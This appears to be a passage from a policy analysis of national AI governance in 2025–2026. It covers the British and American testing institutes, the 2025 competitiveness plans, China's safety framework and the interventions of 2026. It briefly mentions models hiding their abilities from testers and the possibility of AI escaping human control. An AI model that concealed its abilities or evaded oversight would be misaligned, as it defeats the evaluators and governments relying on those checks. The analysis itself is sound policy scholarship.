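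Both sides are partly right. A British law could deal with a reluctant company that wants to sell in Britain, but it would help much less against a request from the White House, since American companies have more to fear from their own government. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory access among ten gaps in British policy, but acknowledges that most leading developers are outside the country's jurisdiction.

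### No power to stop a release

The same committee wants the state to be able to restrict or halt a dangerous model. Britain has no frontier AI law that would allow this, although the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes an earlier government plan that would have made companies' voluntary promises binding.

Araujo and colleagues argue that without regulatory duties, the institutes could stay small, hire experts quickly and avoid political fights. They add that companies may speak more openly to a tester that cannot punish them, and that another agency can do the regulating. They also see a case for combining testing and regulation, because a regulator with its own technical experts may write better rules.

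The reply works only if the other agency exists. The United States showed in June 2026 that it had other means. Anthropic took two new models offline after the government barred foreign nationals from using them, according to O'Brien (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Britain's institute is far better funded, but Britain has no equivalent power over the companies.

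Legal power would also be of limited use if the tests were unreliable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several systems of AI governance, rates the British institute's transparency as adequate but criticises its dependence on voluntary cooperation. It adds that compulsory testing would not be enough if a model could hide its abilities from the testers. The institute also warned in July 2026 that evaluations with small computing budgets can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack.

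### Too narrow a view of safety

Some critics think the institutes study the wrong dangers. According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee said that the British government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and should pay more attention to economic opportunities and to near-term security and social risks. The committee also warned of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to shape the rules. Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, argued that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a job centre.

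Araujo and colleagues argue that existing agencies can handle AI in their own sectors, but few have the expertise to examine the most advanced models. A small body that tried to cover everything would probably do less about catastrophic risk.

The early British institute also worked on a broader range of issues than its critics suggest. In one experiment, it asked a model for career advice for teenagers who liked French and history. The model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time for those with affluent parents and 13% of the time for those with less affluent parents. The objection about real-world effects is harder to answer, because a government can know that a model can explain how to make a weapon without knowing how many people will try to make one or whether anyone will stop them.

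## Did the 2025 turn to competitiveness push catastrophic risk out of national strategies?

The turn to competitiveness pushed out some risks and left others in place, and the pattern differed from country to country. In 2025 Britain, the United States and China all published AI plans that were mainly about growth and national power. Britain's plan left out the concern about AGI in its 2021 strategy. The American plan kept the previous administration's concern about AI-assisted weapons but did not mention AGI. Chinese officials wrote about loss of control more openly than before, but in a technical document rather than their main AI plan.

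### The case that governments retreated

Kraus (2025), in the Lawfare article *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, begins with the G7's June 2025 statement on AI and prosperity, which does not contain the word "safety". The leaders worried mainly about strain on power grids and people missing out on the technology. Two years earlier, the G7 had drawn up a code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves.

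The summits that began at Bletchley changed in a similar way. France hosted the third one in Paris in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. It produced investment pledges worth more than 100 billion euros, and the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Within months Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes.

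The United States and Britain also refused to sign the Paris summit's closing statement, which dealt with AI ethics. Britain's refusal is weak evidence of a retreat from addressing catastrophic risk, because its government complained that the statement did too little to address national security.

Kraus attributes the change above all to the Trump administration, which saw regulation as a threat to American companies and suspected that "AI safety" was often a cover for left-wing social policy. Rivalry with China also contributed, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 and Nvidia's shares had record losses. Technology companies lobbied against rules, and AI was starting to make a lot of money, which made its benefits more believable.

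Trump cannot be the whole explanation, because France changed its position on general-purpose models a year before his election. In late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for these models in the EU's AI Act, although it had proposed covering them 18 months earlier. In between, ChatGPT had come out and the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. One of Mistral's co-founders, a former French digital minister, warned that the Act could kill the company.

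Kraus's evidence is mostly summit texts, alliance documents and the names of institutes. A summit statement reflects what the host wants to discuss that year, and a government can keep funding work that the statement leaves out. Kraus mentions the British and American plans only briefly, so his argument needs checking against them.

### Britain: an institute but no AGI

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and the prime minister endorsed it on the day it came out. Most of its 50 recommendations concern data centres, data, skills and the use of AI in public services. When Clifford weighs risks, he compares investing too much with investing too little, and he considers the second far more dangerous.

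The plan does not mention AGI, loss of control or misuse. That is odd, because Clifford expected systems that could "reason, plan and act" to arrive very soon, and thought AI could be a dominant factor in national security by 2029. In 2021, when such systems looked much more distant, the government had promised to assess the risk of non-aligned AGI.

Clifford did recommend that the government keep funding and expanding the AI Safety Institute and invest in tools to check whether AI systems "work as intended", which is relevant to accidents. He also wanted any law on frontier models to preserve the trust the institute had built with companies. But if regulators proved too timid about innovation, he suggested that ministers consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance" that could override a sector's rules by licensing trials of AI products.

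In its response, the UK government went further than Clifford on safety. It said it intended to make the institute a statutory body and would consult on a law to protect people from "critical risks" from the next generation of the most powerful models. According to a ministerial statement, the government had already said in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it intended to legislate. The response gave spring 2025 as the delivery date, but Britain still has no such law.

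### The United States: weapons, biosecurity and control

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan tells agencies to remove regulations that hinder AI and to consider withholding AI funding from states with burdensome rules. It also tells the federal standards agency, NIST, to delete references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its guidance on AI risk.

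Near the end of the plan, though, the White House warned that the most powerful AI systems might soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It assigned the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, to work with developers to test frontier models for these dangers. Because CAISI already existed, the testing counts as an instrument against misuse, although the plan set aside no money for it.

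The biosecurity section is more specific. Laboratories can order custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers, so someone might design a pathogen with a model's help and then order the parts. The White House wanted every institution with federal research funding to use suppliers that check both the requested sequence and the customer. It also wanted enforcement, without which an agency might have accepted a laboratory's word that it complied, and a way for suppliers to share data on suspicious buyers. These measures would stop some dangerous orders whether or not AI was involved, but the funding requirement would not cover privately funded laboratories.

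The plan calls for response teams and official playbooks that cover AI failures, so that a faulty system does less damage to essential services.

Loss of control is harder to classify. The White House acknowledged that even experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and it proposed a research programme on interpretability, AI control and robustness, led by DARPA, the military research agency. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, points out that the plan justifies this research by the difficulty of using unpredictable systems in national security. Some of the research would also help against loss of control, but the plan mentions neither that danger nor AGI.

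The Action Plan omits some risks that earlier American documents covered. The research plans of 2016 and 2019 each had a paragraph on self-improving machines, and the 2023 update mentioned existential risk from AGI. But those were research agendas, and the White House promised another one. The Action Plan's closest predecessor as general policy is President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office. That order explicitly covered AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the Action Plan continued an existing concern.

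### China: adoption in the plan, loss of control in the annex

China's main AI policy of the year was the *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), in which the State Council set out how AI should spread through the economy. The targets were for smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The one paragraph on risk, near the end, covers hallucinations, bias and opaque models. In it, the State Council promises systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. These commitments concern accidents, and the document doesn't mention AGI or loss of control.

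A month earlier, China had presented the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) at a conference in Shanghai. It calls on all countries to build systems for testing AI risks and to make AI services traceable to prevent misuse. As a proposal to other governments, it creates no duties inside China.

The most detailed Chinese text on catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator released in September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the framework warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommends that developers keep such material out of their training data. To guard against loss of control, the framework recommends that people make the final decision at critical stages and that systems have "circuit breakers"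 for extreme situations. According to China Daily (2025), it also says that AI becoming self-aware and trying to escape human control cannot be ruled out. The State Council's closest reference to such a risk in 2017 was the obscure phrase "robot alienation".

The framework is not binding, and its attention is divided among nearly thirty risks. Some of its remedies are thin. For dangerous open models, which anyone can download and modify, it recommends only stronger assessment of security flaws. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless think it matters, because Chinese regulators turn such guidance into standards quickly. Four months after the first version, the same standards body published a draft list of the standards needed to apply it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within another nine months. But the Communist Party has always regulated content most eagerly,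 so the labelling rules are weak evidence of how fast it would act on circuit breakers. Even Sheehan and Singer judge that China still gives development more weight than risk.

| Document | Accidents | Misuse | Loss of control | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, action plan and response | Commitment: tools to check that systems work | Not named, but more support for the institute that tests for it | Not named, but more support for the institute that tests for it | Nothing |
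| US, action plan | Commitment: incident response | Instrument: testing by CAISI. Commitment: DNA screening | Not named, but a commitment to research on control | Nothing |
| China, AI+ opinions | Commitment: monitoring and emergency response | Nothing specific | Nothing | Nothing |
| China, safety framework 2.0 | Non-binding guidance | Non-binding guidance on weapons knowledge | Non-binding guidance on human control | Mention of possible self-awareness |

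### Five other governments

Kraus also sees signs of the retreat in new laws in Japan and South Korea and in the EU's decision to withdraw a proposed AI liability directive. The table lists such measures alongside the same governments' actions on safety.

| Government | Promoting AI or easing rules | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| India | Guidelines of November 2025 that propose no separate AI law | The guidelines list loss of control among the risks; a safety institute works through existing organisations |
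| Japan | A 2025 act to promote AI research and use, with no penalties | The safety institute continues, with voluntary guidance for companies |
| South Korea | A basic act on AI, in force since January 2026, which includes support for the industry | The act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks |
| Australia | A national plan of December 2025 that dropped proposed mandatory guardrails | A new safety institute with A$29.9 million |
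| EU | A plan of April 2025 for large computing centres; the liability directive withdrawn | Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to manage risks that include loss of control |

South Korea and the EU have the strongest instruments, both written into law. Australia moved in opposite directions, giving up binding rules within days of announcing an institute. The growth of institutes and duties fits Faveri and Bhasin's finding that newer strategies give safety frameworks more weight.

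### The renamed institutes

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. It said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, but it kept its work on chemical and biological weapons, hacking, safeguards and loss of control. It also gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In 2026 it was still testing unreleased models.

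Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the American institute in June 2025 and renamed it CAISI. According to the House Science Committee (2026), he told it to serve as the industry's main contact in government for AI testing, evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and compare American systems with those of adversaries. Kraus writes that it also had to guard against foreign regulation of American technology. The Action Plan then added the task of checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

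In January 2026 the committee described CAISI as testing the most advanced American and foreign models. The Action Plan gives CAISI a role in more than a dozen recommended actions, from setting standards for secure data centres to incident response. With its small budget, it can hardly do all of them well.

### Retreat, narrowing or self-interest?

Those who see the turn as a retreat can accept most of this and still have a good argument. Kraus worries that governments will need shared plans and trust if AI causes an international emergency, and that they cannot build either quickly. A testing laboratory in London does not replace an agreement between states. Omissions can also matter at home. Once a strategy stops mentioning AGI, no official has to report on it, and Britain's promised law on powerful models has been delayed without breaking any commitment in its plan.

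Governments may instead have narrowed safety to national security. They dropped bias and misinformation, which had become partisan issues in the United States, and kept weapons and cyberattacks, which worry politicians of every party. This reading explains the American plan and both renamed institutes better than a general retreat does. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the section on frontier models most of all, but said the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, found six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk.

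The interpretation that the 2025 strategies narrowed catastrophic risk to security threats fits Britain's action plan less well, because the plan does not discuss misuse. Loss of control also fits poorly within a security focus, because security agencies naturally look for an enemy, such as a terrorist or a foreign state, and there is none when a model escapes its own developer's control. Britain's AI Security Institute studies the problem anyway, but the American plan does not require CAISI to do so.

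Even where security framing keeps a risk on the agenda, it may lower the standard of protection. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, base this objection on the history of nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, proposed a risk threshold for nuclear power, a level of risk above which somebody must act. His threshold was about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought engineers should calculate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. Regulators and elected representatives set such thresholds in the middle of an arms race with the Soviet Union.

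No comparable limit exists for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some safety organisations have filled the gap, using a supposed race with China to justify putting unreliable systems into weapons and infrastructure. If those systems fail or an enemy exploits them, the race will have weakened the country. They also criticise people who warn of extinction, arguing that speculative dangers distract from the ordinary safety engineering that would disqualify many AI systems from military use.

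The objection predates the Action Plan, but the plan gives it some support. The White House admitted that frontier models are poorly understood, yet it told the Department of Defense to move tasks permanently to AI as quickly as practicable once it had automated them successfully, without setting a level of reliability that systems must reach first. But it also proposed research to make such systems more predictable, and testing for weapons risks does not by itself commit anyone to a lower threshold. The objection is stronger against the rush to deploy AI than against testing by security agencies.

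A third view treats risk management as part of competitiveness. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that being first to advanced AI only starts a longer contest, in which countries collect benefits over many years but also suffer losses from accidents. Some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however good the safety devices are, so a country should aim for the largest net benefit. For example, a country that gains 100 from AI and loses 40 to failures and misuse is behind a slower rival that gains 80 and loses 10.

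Jackson's argument that preventing AI accidents gives a country a competitive advantage is probably the one most likely to persuade a finance ministry, and traces of it appear in the plans of 2025. Clifford wrote that safety and assurance can drive growth, and the White House wanted interpretable models so that it could use them more. But Jackson deliberately focuses on accidents that are worse than minor mishaps and fall short of global catastrophe. If a system escaped control and harmed everyone, careful countries would suffer along with careless ones, so competition gives each government too little reason to pay for prevention. Jackson makes a good case for including accident prevention in a growth strategy, but a weaker one for relying on competition to prevent loss of control.

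### What governments did in 2026

China's legislature approved a new five-year plan in March 2026, as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) records. The plan covers the whole economy, so it is not a national AI strategy. But a report from the state planning agency, published alongside the plan, called for progress on AI legislation and faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). The previous year's report had mentioned the subject only briefly.

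The American government changed course more sharply. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), in Lawfare, describes the result as licensing in practice.

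A year earlier, the same administration had promised to free companies from red tape. Its intervention suggests that the competitiveness framing of 2025 did not stop it from acting once a model looked dangerous enough. The intervention also supports the view that Washington had narrowed safety to security, and it supports part of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public cannot judge how much risk the government is willing to accept.

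Loss of control regained attention at the top of the British government on 30 November 2026, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, he warned that systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

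The committee gives the subject a body inside government, which the 2025 plan did not. The compact is still a proposal, and it would need the support of the United States and China to affect most frontier developers. *Business Quarter* reported in December that Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The law announced in the 2024 King's Speech will therefore have to wait longer.
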